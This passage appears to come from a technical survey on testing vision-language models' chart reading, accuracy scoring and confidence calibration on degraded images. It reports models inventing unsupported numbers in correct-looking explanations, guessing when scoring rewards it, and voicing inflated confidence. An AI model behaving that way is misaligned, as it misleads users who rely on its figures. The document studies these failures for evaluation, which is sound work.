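This measure is also too lenient when the axis doesn't start at zero. Suppose a chart's values and axis both run from 9,800 to 10,000. A model that reads the lowest point as 9,890 has placed it almost halfway up the axis, but the error is only 0.9% of the largest value. ParseBench-2's formula would give full credit, because it allows an error of 98, which is 1% of 9,800. Using only 2% of the range would cut the allowance to 4.

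Relative Mapping Similarity is useful for evaluating systems that have to produce a complete table, including labels. On ChartQA, where many charts have printed values, GPT-5.1 scored 84.8 out of 100, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 87.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 88.2. Berkane and colleagues also tested them on 1,000 synthetic charts without printed values and with about seven times as many data points. On those charts, GPT-5.1 scored 51.3, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 61.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.8. A single score doesn't distinguish misread values from missing rows or wrong labels, so a tester should count those errors separately.

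An average can also hide one bad number in a large table. If 99 of 100 values are right, most whole-table measures give about 99 points. ParseBench-2 therefore uses the lower of a table score much like the one above and a cap that falls with each serious error. The first value that is off by more than three times the allowance lowers the cap by 10 points, so a table with one such error could score at most 90. The first missing value lowers the cap by 5 points. On charts with more than ten values, further errors of the same severity lower it by less.

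Doulcet and colleagues set the size of these penalties by judgment, and they tuned the metric on the same kinds of error they used to evaluate it. They work at LlamaIndex, which makes LlamaParse, the system with the highest chart score (92.6). Claude Opus 5.5 scored 74.1. The lowest score was 1.2, partly because several systems describe charts by default instead of extracting the data.

### Measuring the error in position

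Logarithmic axes need a different measure, because equal distances on them stand for equal ratios. One solution is to measure how far the answer is from the correct position, as a share of the axis length:

$$e=\frac{|f(y)-f(t)|}{|f(v_1)-f(v_0)|}$$

The axis runs from $v_0$ to $v_1$. For a linear axis, $f(v)$ is just $v$, and for a logarithmic one it is $\log v$.

On a logarithmic axis from 1 to 10,000 that covers 400 pixels, reading 40 as 47 is an error of 7 pixels, or 1.75% of the axis. Reading 4,000 as 4,700 is also an error of 7 pixels. But relative to a largest value of 10,000, the first error is 0.07% and the second is 7%. If the values span the whole axis, ParseBench-2's formula would give an allowance of about 200. A point at 40 could then be read as 240, which is 78 pixels too high, and still get full credit.

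A relative tolerance works better on this log axis, where 5% is about 2 pixels everywhere. But if each factor of ten covered only 20 pixels, 5% would be less than half a pixel, and even a careful reader would often be marked wrong.

If error is measured in position, the tester can set the tolerance from the reading resolution. If blur leaves the top of a bar uncertain by 8 pixels either way on a 400-pixel axis, a tolerance of 2% of the axis length would be fair. Measuring position also works for axes that don't start at zero, where reading 9,800 as 9,890 becomes an error of 45% of the axis length. The tester has to record the ends and type of every axis, which is easy for synthetic charts but takes some work for real ones.

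### When a guess pays

Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, an abstention scores 0 and a wrong answer loses $k$ points. A model with a probability $p$ of being right can expect $p-k(1-p)$ points from answering. That is more than zero only if

$$p>\frac{k}{1+k}$$

With $k=3$, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the model is more than 75% likely to be right. With $k=0$, any chance above zero is enough, so never abstaining maximizes the expected score. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) uses this relation in prompts for text questions, with penalties of 1, 3 and 4 points for thresholds of 50%, 75% and 80%. Another of its prompts gives 1 point for a right answer, 0.75 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer, which also sets the threshold at 75%.

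Some exams subtract just enough for wrong answers that blind guessing gains nothing on average. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) includes a prompt with this rule, under which a wrong answer to a question with $N$ options loses $1/(N-1)$ points. Guessing then breaks even when the chance of being right is $1/N$, which would be 20% for the five-statement questions in CHART NOISe. A model that could rule out just one statement would still gain by guessing, so a test meant to discourage overconfident answers needs a larger penalty.

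The chance of being right also depends on the tolerance. For the earlier blurred bar, whose value could be anywhere from 45 to 49, the answer "47" is always within 5% but is within 1 unit only half the time. With $k=3$, a model should answer under the 5% tolerance and abstain under the 1-unit tolerance.

The best value of $k$ depends on how much harm a wrong number does compared with a blank. The choice of $k$ can change which model scores higher, for example when model A gets 70 of 100 questions right and 30 wrong, while model B gets 60 right and 10 wrong and abstains on 30.

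| Penalty for a wrong answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 60 |
| 1 | 40 | 50 |
| 3 | −20 | 30 |

If a tester publishes the numbers of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, readers can apply their own penalty.

All sixteen models in PlotGround answered every question. With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, nine of them would have scored below zero at the 5% tolerance and would have done better to abstain on every question. The models were not told of such a penalty. In October and November 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported results on factual text questions. Gemini 4 Argon had guessed on 4% of the questions it failed to answer correctly, and GPT-6.2 Astra had guessed on 59% of those it failed to answer correctly.

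### Which chart tests give credit for abstaining

Most chart tests give credit for an abstention only if the question has no answer.

| Test | What a model gets for abstaining |
|---|---|
| PlotGround, CHAOS | No credit, as for a wrong answer |
| ExChart-Bench | An error of 100%, the worst possible |
| ParseBench-2 | A smaller loss than for a badly wrong value |
| ChartQAPro, ChartHal | Credit on unanswerable questions only |
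| SciFigBench, hidden text | Recorded as admitted uncertainty, separately from accuracy |

ExChart-Bench gives the strongest incentive to guess. If a chart's values are spread evenly between 0 and 400, a model that always answers 200 without reading the chart will have an average error of about 25%, while a model that leaves every cell blank will have an error of 100%.

Relative Mapping Similarity can reward a model for leaving a value blank if the scoring program doesn't count blank cells as entries. Adding an entry then raises the expected score only if the entry's expected credit is more than half the table's current score. Suppose a model has seven of eight values exactly right. It scores 93.3 if it leaves the last value blank, 87.5 if it guesses wrong and 100 if it guesses right. Guessing therefore raises its expected score only if the guess has more than about a 47% chance of being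 right.

Under ParseBench-2's rules for hedged answers, writing "approximately 438.2" loses no points, but replacing each value with a small range, such as 410–415 for 412.5, counts as a minor error and should lose between 1 and 25 points. Yet Doulcet and colleagues describe giving such ranges as what "a cautious reader of an unlabeled chart" would do. For a badly blurred bar, a range is the most honest answer, but a model would score better by giving only the midpoint. A fair score for ranges has to consider both their width and how often they contain the true value.

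### Correct answers with invented explanations

Suppose someone asks which month has the tallest bar on a chart whose axis has no numbers. A model replies, "March, at 47.3, compared with 41.8 for April." March is correct, so the model gets full marks, but it has fabricated both values.

In *Beyond Answer Correctness* (2026), Dahiya and Saini used 200 items from ChartQAPro to measure how often a model gives the correct answer but also makes claims that the chart does not support. This happened in 87.1% of their base model's correct answers. They then trained the model in stages, first to handle charts and then to keep its explanations faithful to the image, which reduced the share to 35.7%.

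The base model answered almost all of these questions correctly. Models from early 2025 typically got about half of ChartQAPro's questions right or fewer, so this sample may not be representative. The figures also cover every kind of unsupported claim, not only invented numbers.

The length of an explanation strongly affects this measure. If each claim independently has a 10% chance of being unsupported, an explanation with 20 claims has an 88% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim. With four claims, the chance is 34%. A model could therefore improve as much as Dahiya and Saini's did by making fewer claims, even if each claim were no more reliable. There is no evidence that this happened, but the possibility is a good reason to report the share of claims that are unsupported as well as the share of responses that contain one.

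A tester can check every number in the explanation against the chart's data, using the same tolerance as for final answers, and count fabricated values separately.

### Letting another model grade

Testers often use another model to grade free-form responses, because a program can't easily recognise all the ways a model can decline to answer, but these judges also make mistakes. GPT-4o, the judge that Oamen and colleagues used, failed to flag most of the chart descriptions that contained invented content. Its instructions were also loose. They allowed axis ranges within 10% of the stated value and any "reasonable" reading of a value marked as approximate, which left GPT-4o to decide what was reasonable.

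Doulcet and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 5.5 as a judge by showing it a page and two transcriptions and asking which was better. It usually preferred a correct transcription to one with an error. But when both had errors, it chose the one with the more severe error 29% of the time. It also often preferred one of two transcriptions that differed only in harmless formatting. The team defined severity by its own policy and made only one comparison per case, so the 29% is a rough figure.

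Judges can also have trouble recognising abstentions. *MARO* (2026) tests systems that answer text questions about Korean policy reports. On 80 responses to unanswerable questions, the judge's labels matched people's verdicts on refusal 45 times, while a set of written rules matched them 67 times. One system never refused outright, but usually said that the information was missing and then offered something related. Scoring these responses as answers rather than abstentions makes the system look overconfident instead of careful.

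A response such as "The axis has no numbers, but the bar is probably around 47" would raise the same problem. A tester should decide in advance how to count it. In a test for fabricated values, it makes sense to count it as a fabricated value with a warning, because a user may copy the 47 and ignore the rest.

A program grades numbers more consistently than a judge, but it can also lose information. The program that He and colleagues used for ExChart-Bench extracts the number from each cell and discards any other text, so it would treat "47" and "unreadable, perhaps 47" as the same answer. A tester who keeps the original responses can check for such cases by hand, starting with responses that contain both a number and a word such as "unclear", "perhaps" or "cannot".

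## Measuring whether confidence matches accuracy

Once a tester can mark each reading right or wrong, they can check the model's calibration by comparing those marks with its confidence.

### Fixing the tolerance first

A model's confidence in its chart readings can be compared with its accuracy only after the tester sets a tolerance, which is how far a reading can be from the true value and still count as correct. In PlotGround, GPT-5.6 Luna was within 5% of the true value on 83.8% of the questions and within 2% on 69.7%. The test did not record confidence, but if the model had been 85% confident in every answer, its confidence would have been about right at the 5% tolerance and about 15 points too high at the 2% tolerance.

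The prompt also needs to state the tolerance. If it says only "How confident are you?", a model may give its confidence that it found the right bar, or that it has the right whole number. It is clearer to ask for the probability that the answer is within 1 unit of the true value.

### Asking for a percentage

The simplest way to get a confidence score from a model is to ask for one. In *Know What You do not Know*, Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025) ended each question with a request to rate confidence in the answer from 0 to 100%. This works with any model, and one percentage covers the whole answer, even when the answer is a number that spans several tokens. But the percentage is also generated text, and a model may tend to write "90%" regardless of how likely its answer is to be right.

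The way a model is asked to express its confidence affects how overconfident it appears. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) reports that, in situations that called for uncertainty, a language model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it used words, 27% when it could abstain, and 80% when it had to give a number. If vision-language models behave the same way when reading charts, asking for a percentage could miss uncertainty that they would express in words.

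Having a model assess the image before it solves the problem can improve calibration a little. In *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had a model first describe the image and rate its confidence in the description, then solve the problem and rate its confidence in the answer. This lowered the expected calibration error of Qwen2.5-VL 72B from 0.43 to 0.37, which is still very high.

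Some models don't give a usable confidence percentage. In a small pilot for *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, SmolVLM succeeded in only one of five attempts with the best prompt. Testers should therefore report how many answers included a usable percentage.

### Reading token probabilities

A model assigns a probability to every possible next token as it writes, and a tester can use these probabilities to measure confidence. The tester must either run the model themselves or use a service that returns the probabilities. Measuring confidence this way is easy for multiple-choice questions. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) uses models that write each answer letter as a single token, so the letter's probability can be used directly as the confidence.

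A number often takes several tokens. Suppose a model writes "47.3" as four tokens, with these probabilities:

| Token | 4 | 7 | . | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.15 |

The average is 0.62. The product, which is the probability of writing exactly "47.3", is about 0.06. Neither is the probability of being within 1 unit, because the model might also have written "47", "46.9" or "48.1". The figure that a tester needs is the total probability of all the numbers that are close enough to the answer $y$:

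$$c=\sum_{v:\,|v-y|\le\tau}P(v)$$

Here $\tau$ is the tolerance and $P(v)$ is the probability that the model writes the number $v$, summed over the different ways of writing it, such as "47" and "47.0".

The probability of a single digit can overstate or understate a model's certainty about the whole number. If a model assigns equal probability to 49 and 51, its first digit is a toss-up between 4 and 5, even though it has located the bar to within 2 units. Averaging certainty across all the pieces of an answer can also mislead. In tests of text models, *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) found higher certainty on digits than on ordinary words, and on the later pieces of a split word than on the first. A long number could therefore get a high average just because it has more pieces. Leaving out the later pieces did not consistently help to separate right answers from wrong ones.

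*Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) uses a workable method to calculate the probability of two-digit answers. The probability of 47 is the probability that the first digit is 4 times the probability that 7 follows it. A lone "4" counts as the number 4 only if the output ends there. The study excludes cases from its main analyses if the valid answers visible to the researchers account for less than 90% of the total probability. On blurred charts, this rule could bias the results because it would be most likely to exclude cases where the model spreads its probability over many values.

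Commercial services also limit which probabilities a tester can see. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) notes that OpenAI and DeepSeek returned only the 20 most likely tokens at each step, and only along the sequence the model wrote. If the answer is "47", a tester can see how likely a first digit of 5 was, but not which digit would have followed it. With an open model, the tester can supply the 5 and see the probabilities for the next digit. Asking for whole numbers on an axis from 0 to 100 keeps this manageable, since there are only 101 possible answers.

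Token probabilities are harder to use as a measure of confidence when a model reasons before answering. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found that reasoning usually made the token probabilities of the final answer less well calibrated. For one InternVL3 model on visual mathematics problems, the calibration error rose from 0.047 to 0.200. A likely reason is that the reasoning already contains the answer, so the final probabilities only reflect how likely the model is to copy it. Agreement between repeated answers, however, became better calibrated with reasoning.

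### Four measures for the same readings

Suppose a model reads 100 bars, and the tester marks the answers with a fixed tolerance:

| Confidence | Readings | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 25 points |
| 75% | 40 | 26 | 65% | 10 points |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by group size. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, defines it as

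$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m-\text{confidence}_m\bigr|$$

where $n_m$ is the number of answers in group $m$ and $N$ is the total. Here the result is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.19.

The ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. *Overconfidence is Key* (Groot and Valdenegro-Toro, 2024) therefore introduced a net calibration error, which keeps the sign of each gap. Subtracting confidence from accuracy gives −0.19 here, and the minus sign means overconfidence. Positive and negative gaps can cancel in the net figure, so it should appear next to the ECE.

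The ECE also tends to be too high when groups are small. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives ten answers at 70% confidence. It will not always get exactly seven right, and chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.11 between its accuracy and its confidence. With 100 answers, the average gap is about 0.04.

The Brier score needs no groups. It is the average squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

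$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-o_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. The example scores 0.259, slightly worse than the 0.25 the model would get by giving 50% confidence every time. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means a model gets the best expected score by reporting its true probability of being right.

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. In the example it is 0.53, because the two groups have nearly the same accuracy.

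A risk-coverage curve shows what a user would gain by accepting only the most confident answers. Coverage is the share of answers accepted, and risk is the share of those that are wrong. The risk is 32% if the user accepts all 100 readings and 30% if they accept only the 60 at 95% confidence, so setting aside the other 40 to check by hand would make the accepted readings only slightly more reliable. The area under the curve summarises it in one number, with lower being better.

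Now suppose the tester corrects the model's confidence, replacing 95% with 70% and 75% with 65%.

| Measure | Original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0.19 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.259 | 0.217 |
| AUROC | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Risk at 60% coverage | 30% | 30% |

The corrected confidence is perfectly calibrated on these readings but still almost useless for deciding which to check. A tester therefore needs at least one measure of calibration and one of ranking.

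### Scoring an interval

A tester can also ask the model for an interval, such as one with a 90% chance of containing the true value. This suits charts well because it needs only a prompt, avoids combining digit probabilities, and doesn't require the tester to choose a tolerance. But the ends of the interval are generated text too, so they may reflect the ranges the model usually writes as much as its uncertainty about the value.

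The coverage of a set of intervals is the share that contain the true value, which is different from coverage in risk-coverage curves. A well-calibrated model's 90% intervals contain the true value 90% of the time. Valdenegro-Toro suggests checking several confidence levels by plotting coverage against the requested confidence.

Coverage alone is easy to cheat. On an axis from 0 to 100, a model could answer "0 to 100" for nine charts out of ten and "3 to 4" for the tenth, and its coverage would be about 90%. Width has to count as well. The interval score combines the two. For an interval from $L$ to $U$ and a true value $t$, it is

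$$(U-L)+\frac{2}{\alpha}\,d$$

where $d$ is the distance from $t$ to the nearest end of the interval, or zero if $t$ is inside, and $\alpha$ is the share of misses that the confidence level allows. For a 90% interval, $\alpha$ is 0.1, so each unit outside the interval costs 20 points. Lower is better.

If the true value is 52, the interval 45 to 49 has a width of 4 and misses by 3, which adds a penalty of 60, so it scores 64. The interval 40 to 56 contains the value, so its score is its width, 16.

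The score also discourages intervals that are too wide. For the earlier blurred bar, whose value was equally likely to be anywhere from 45 to 49, these are the average results for several 90% intervals:

| Interval | Coverage | Width | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46.5 to 47.5 | 25% | 1 | 12.25 |
| 45.2 to 48.8 | 90% | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| 45 to 49 | 100% | 4 | 4 |
| 40 to 54 | 100% | 14 | 14 |
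| 0 to 100 | 100% | 100 | 100 |

The best interval is the one that leaves out 5% at each end.

Interval scores are in the units of the chart, so a single chart with values in the millions could dominate an average. Dividing each score by the range of the axis avoids this. On a logarithmic axis, both the score and the range should be calculated from the logarithms of the values. For the chart with two similar blues, the model should give a probability for each of the two values instead of an interval.

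### Intervals that are too narrow

The first tests of such intervals on images were tiny. In December 2023, Groot and Valdenegro-Toro showed GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision six photographs from Japan and asked for counts with 95% intervals. They list five of the questions, and none of the models' ten intervals contains the true count. For a photograph with 201 pieces of sushi, GPT-4V answered 155 to 159 and Gemini answered 155 to 165. For one with 23 lamps, GPT-4V answered 12 to 22 and Gemini answered 15 to 19. Both lamp intervals count equally as misses when measuring coverage, but the interval score adds the interval's width to a penalty of 40 points per unit of the miss, giving GPT-4V 50 and Gemini 164, where lower is better.

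Borszukovszki and colleagues later asked three models 13 counting questions about clean and damaged photographs. In most cases, the models' 95% intervals contained the true count less than 25% of the time, even when the photographs were undamaged. Often a model's best guess was reasonably close to the true count, but its interval was far too narrow. With only 13 questions per condition, the percentages are imprecise, but the shortfall from 95% is too large to be due to chance.

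Larger tests with text questions show the same problem. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) asked models to estimate quantities to the nearest power of ten, such as the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania. When GPT-4o mini was asked for 90%, 95% and 99% intervals, its intervals contained the answer 63%, 59% and 64% of the time, so asking for more certainty made almost no difference to coverage. When the team instead built the intervals from the model's token probabilities, coverage rose to 85%, 89% and 90%. This method was practical because each answer was a single integer.

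Newer models do better but still fall short. *QuantSightBench* (2026) tests numerical forecasts that models make using retrieved information. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best coverage, with 90% intervals that contained the true value 79.1% of the time, compared with 75.3% for GPT-5.4 and 61.5% for DeepSeek v3.2. The forecasts concern future values, so we can't infer from these figures how wide an interval the same models would give for the value of a bar they can see in a chart.

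Testers can use conformal prediction to correct intervals that are too narrow. Epstein and colleagues first measured how far each true value fell outside its interval on questions with known answers, counting the distance as negative when the value was inside. With 99 such questions and 90% intervals, the method moves both ends of every new interval outwards by the 90th smallest distance. If that distance were 3 units, "45 to 49" would become "42 to 52". In their test, this brought coverage close to the requested levels. At the 99% level, it cut the average interval score of three models from 293 to 119.

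The guarantee holds only if the new questions are like the ones used for the correction. A correction based on clean charts could leave the intervals for blurred charts much too narrow.

### Stated confidence across tasks

Xuan and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on confidence stated as a percentage. They tested models on images, videos, factual questions and mathematics, and found most of them overconfident. The table shows results for six of the models on two of the datasets. MMMU-Pro has problems from many academic subjects, and MathVista has visual mathematics problems, some about charts.

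| Model | MMMU-Pro accuracy | MMMU-Pro ECE | MathVista accuracy | MathVista ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73.7% | 0.047 | 50.0% | 0.242 |
| o4-mini | 68.7% | 0.174 | 48.5% | 0.388 |
| o1 | 70.4% | 0.245 | 46.7% | 0.474 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.0% | 0.321 | 47.9% | 0.485 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 53.8% | 0.392 | 49.9% | 0.466 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 38.7% | 0.496 | 45.5% | 0.418 |

On MMMU-Pro, o3 was only 3 points more accurate than o1, but its calibration error was about a fifth as large, so better accuracy alone can't explain its better calibration. Xuan and colleagues credit the ability to reason with images, which o3 and o4-mini have. But both are closed OpenAI models and may differ from the other models in more than this ability.

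The MathVista figures may be unreliable. All ten models in the main comparison scored between 43% and 50% on it, while their scores on MathVision, another set of visual mathematics problems, ranged from 25% to 56%. The narrow range on MathVista could mean that the scoring marked some correct answers as wrong, in which case the true calibration errors would be smaller. The results also don't separate chart questions from the rest.

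In another of their experiments, which is closer to chart reading, the models received the same mathematical function as either a graph or an equation. On the mathematics problems in this set, Qwen2.5-VL 72B had an ECE of 0.353 with images and 0.008 with text. The corresponding figures for GPT-4.1 were 0.111 and 0.007. The text versions were easy, so high confidence was justified. Qwen solved only 60% of the image versions, and an ECE of 0.353 would fit an average confidence of about 95%. Its confidence seems to have stayed high when the harder format made it less accurate.

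### Confidence on damaged photographs

Borszukovszki and colleagues tested whether stated confidence falls as an image gets worse. They asked GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus the counting questions, plus 36 easy and 29 hard questions about photographs. Each photograph appeared in its original form and with noise, blur or JPEG compression at five severities. The team checked more than 3,700 answers by hand.

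On the easy questions, average confidence was higher than accuracy for every model and every kind of damage. On the hard questions, calibration error rose clearly as the damage got more severe, because accuracy fell faster than confidence. In one example, GPT-4V correctly described a tag on a sheep's ear with 95% confidence. After the team added noise to the image, the model answered that there was nothing unusual on the sheep, again with 95% confidence.

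The team excluded refusals from the calculations because a refusal is neither a correct nor an incorrect answer. GPT-4V refused most often on the hard questions and had the lowest calibration error, which may be partly because the calculations left out the images on which it would have been most overconfident. Refusing may still have been appropriate, but a fair comparison has to include the refusal rate as well.

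These models were from 2023 and 2024, and the team could not see their token probabilities. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, from July 2026, compares both kinds of confidence on the same answers. Two small open models, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM, were asked to identify the dish in clean and damaged copies of 100 food photographs, choosing from four options each time. They gave 3,800 answers.

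Qwen's average stated confidence stayed between 87% and 90% in every condition. Its average token probability was much better at separating right answers from wrong ones:

| Strongest setting | Wrong answers out of 100 | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glare | 13 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Shrinking and enlarging | 8 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Motion blur | 7 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
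| Low light | 78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Many of the other conditions had very few errors. On clean photographs, Qwen gave only one wrong answer, so its AUROC of 0.92 depends entirely on how that answer ranks. The conditions in the table are better evidence, and token probabilities did better in the first three. For SmolVLM, token probabilities were also better than chance, but less clearly.

Neither stated confidence nor token probability was much use for judging accuracy in the darkest photographs. Qwen's accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, but its stated confidence fell by only 3 points and its token probability by only 6. A correction fitted to clean photographs improved calibration in most conditions but increased the calibration error in the darkest one from 0.65 to 0.76.

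A follow-up by the same author, *Bigger or Cheaper?* (Ferdous, 2026), casts some doubt on the size of that drop. It reports 60% accuracy for the same model at the same low-light setting, compared with 22% in the earlier paper. It accepted correct answers even when the model ignored the requested format, which might explain part of the difference.

The follow-up supported the main finding. For the 2B model at full precision, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.56, compared with 0.95 for token probability. But stated confidence had the lower calibration error, 0.011 against 0.053, because a model that nearly always gives its confidence as 90% is well calibrated if about 90% of its answers are correct.

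Ferdous also used the probabilities to filter answers, setting a threshold that accepted 90% of the answers on clean photographs and then applying it to the damaged ones. With a 7B model compressed to 4 bits, no wrong answers passed the threshold in any condition, but fewer answers passed overall, down to 39% in the darkest photographs. With the 2B model compressed in the same way, 12% of all answers under strong glare were wrong but passed the threshold.

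Token probabilities are not always this informative. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a newer relative of these models, averaged 99.9% token confidence on 2,000 general questions about photographs but answered 55.6% of them correctly. Its ECE was 0.443. The paper suggests that its method of combining token probabilities over short answers may partly explain the extreme values. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that the measurement method can change which signal looks better, even when the answers are the same. Testers should therefore compare both signals on the task they are testing.

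Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues argue in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (August 2026) that a model's confidence is separate from its answer. They made small, deliberate changes to everyday images that left the model's answer the same, and tested seven ways of reading confidence from inside four models on three sets of questions. In 83 of the 84 combinations, the changes could make wrong answers rank above right ones in confidence more often than not. A model's confidence can therefore change even when its answer doesn't. The changes require an attacker with access to the model, so the result doesn't mean that ordinary blur has the same effect.

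### A test for degraded charts

No published study appears to measure calibration on degraded charts. Apart from the charts in MathVista, the studies above used photographs, text or other kinds of images. CHART NOISe counted warnings on damaged charts but recorded no probabilities, and Oamen and colleagues explicitly left calibration out of SciFigBench.

Two other studies are closely related. *ViTaB-A* (2026) compares stated and token confidence when models identify where in a table an answer comes from. Stated confidence averaged 81% and token confidence 71% when the table was an image, compared with 65% and 74% when it was Markdown text. The format therefore affects the two measures differently, but these averages don't show which is closer to accuracy. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) includes ChartQA questions, but its intervals are for the scores models give as judges, not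 the values they read from charts.

A direct and fairly simple test could start with 300 synthetic bar charts without data labels, each with a 400-pixel axis running from 0 to 100. The data should be invented and the bar heights varied. With 300 charts, an accuracy of 85% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points.

Every chart would appear in several versions:

| Version | Change |
|---|---|
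| Clean | None |
| Mild | Blur with radius 1 |
| Medium | Blur with radius 2, then noise with standard deviation 15 |
| Strong | Blur with radius 3, noise with standard deviation 25, contrast reduced to 70% |
| Coarse | Only every sixteenth row of pixels kept, then enlarged |
| Unrecoverable | All axis numbers covered |

The mild, medium and strong settings come from Ghosh and colleagues. The coarse version is useful because the tester can calculate the ideal confidence. It leaves 25 rows for 100 units, so each row covers 4 units. The uncertainty is the same as for the earlier blurred bar, so an ideal reader would name the middle of the 4-unit band with 50% confidence and give a 90% interval 3.6 units wide. This works only if the tester draws the bars without grey shading at the edges and keeps the axis readable, for instance by redrawing its numbers after the change.

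The tolerance would be 1 unit for all versions. This may be stricter than the image supports on the degraded charts, but a model can still do well on a calibration test by lowering its confidence.

For each readable version, the prompt would ask for four things:

- the best estimate of the value, as a whole number
- the probability that this estimate is within 1 unit of the true value
- a range that has a 90% chance of containing the true value
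- whether the model would leave the value blank in a report

The model has to give an estimate even when it would leave the value blank, so refusals can't remove the hardest charts from the calibration figures. The last question still records whether the model would abstain. Where token probabilities are available, the tester can add up the probabilities of all whole numbers within 1 unit of the answer and compare the total with the stated probability. The token probabilities should come from a separate run that asks only for the number, without any reasoning first.

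The version whose value can't be recovered from the chart needs a prompt that doesn't demand a number, and it needs separate scoring, because any exact value would be fabricated. *VL-Calibration* (2026) similarly compares confidence on problems that can and cannot be answered from the image.

People should answer the same questions about a sample of the charts. Their answers would show how much the blur and noise reduce accuracy, which is harder to calculate for them than for the coarse version.

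The results should list accuracy, average confidence, ECE, Brier score and AUROC for each version, along with the coverage, average width and interval score of the ranges. Because the charts are matched, the tester can compare the change in confidence with the change in accuracy. If accuracy falls from 90% to 55% between the clean and strong versions while confidence falls from 91% to 88%, the model has gone from nearly calibrated to 33 points overconfident. The ranges should also get wider as the charts get harder to read. A model that gives ranges 4 units wide on both clean and strongly blurred charts is not adjusting them for the blur.

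Combining clean and blurred charts into one score could hide overconfidence on the blurred ones. For example, a model that is always 70% confident might get 90% of the clean charts and 50% of the blurred charts right. With equal numbers of each, its overall accuracy is 70% and its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, even though it is 20 points overconfident on the blurred charts.

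## Reducing unsupported values without retraining

Most people who find that a model is overconfident on poor charts cannot retrain it, but they can control which images it receives, what the prompt asks for, how many times it reads each chart, and who or what checks the result.

### Screening for image quality

Shin and colleagues propose checking the quality of every chart image before giving it to a model. A program called ARNIQA scores each image, and charts that score below a set threshold are not passed to the model. They recommend an outside check because models rarely flag any damage except blur. The check also avoids wasting computation on running a large model on unreadable images.

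The clean charts in CHART NOISe had an average score of 0.327. For all ten corruptions, the average was lower at minor severity and lower still at major severity. Shin and colleagues suggest choosing a threshold by experiment, but they did not test whether such a filter reduces wrong answers. Comparing their quality scores with their accuracy results suggests that a single threshold would work poorly:

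| Charts | Average quality score | Claude Sonnet 4, correct out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.327 | 76 |
| Strong JPEG compression | 0.198 | 75 |
| Strong motion blur | 0.196 | 45 |
| Mild pixelation | 0.141 | 72 |
| Strong defocus blur | 0.084 | 51 |
| Strong pixelation | −0.026 | 72 |

Strong JPEG compression and strong motion blur have almost the same score, but Claude answered 30 more questions correctly under JPEG compression. Strong pixelation has the lowest score, and Claude still answered 72 questions correctly.

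A rough estimate of a filter's effect assumes that every chart has the average score for its type and severity of damage. Claude's accuracy over all twenty combinations of type and severity is 66.6%. A threshold of 0.15 would reject four of them, including both levels of pixelation, and raise accuracy on the rest to only 67.7%. A threshold of 0.2 would also remove the strong motion blur and raise accuracy to 71.4%, but it would reject eleven of the twenty combinations, including the JPEG charts that Claude read almost as well as clean ones.

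The score contains some useful information. Its correlation with Claude's accuracy is 0.38 across the twenty combinations, and 0.72 without the two pixelation levels. A filter with a separate threshold for each kind of damage might therefore work, if a program could recognise each kind. The thresholds would also depend on the model, since Gemini 2.5 Pro still got 77 right under strong motion blur.

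ARNIQA scores how distorted an image is, but reading a chart depends on whether particular details are still legible. Pixelation can leave the top of a bar close to its true height, while motion blur can make the axis numbers unreadable. Shin and colleagues suggest training image-quality models on charts. The best training target would probably be whether people can still answer questions about the chart, rather than the amount of distortion added.

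A crisp bar chart without axis numbers would presumably pass the filter, because sharpness measures can't detect missing information. A simple check could catch such charts by running a text-recognition program on the axis, requiring at least two readable numbers, and calculating how many units each pixel covers. Nobody seems to have tested this as a filter for vision-language models.

### Detecting covered areas

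For occlusion, Shin and colleagues propose a second program that marks the covered parts of a chart. They adapted it from a method for finding objects pasted into photographs. If the covered share of the image exceeds a threshold, the system rejects the chart or sends it to a program that tries to restore the covered parts.

The only evidence for this detector is one sentence stating that it successfully located the covered regions in the paper's experiments. The paper does not report how many regions it found or missed, how often it wrongly flagged a legend box or a dark bar as an obstruction, or whether it reduced the models' errors.

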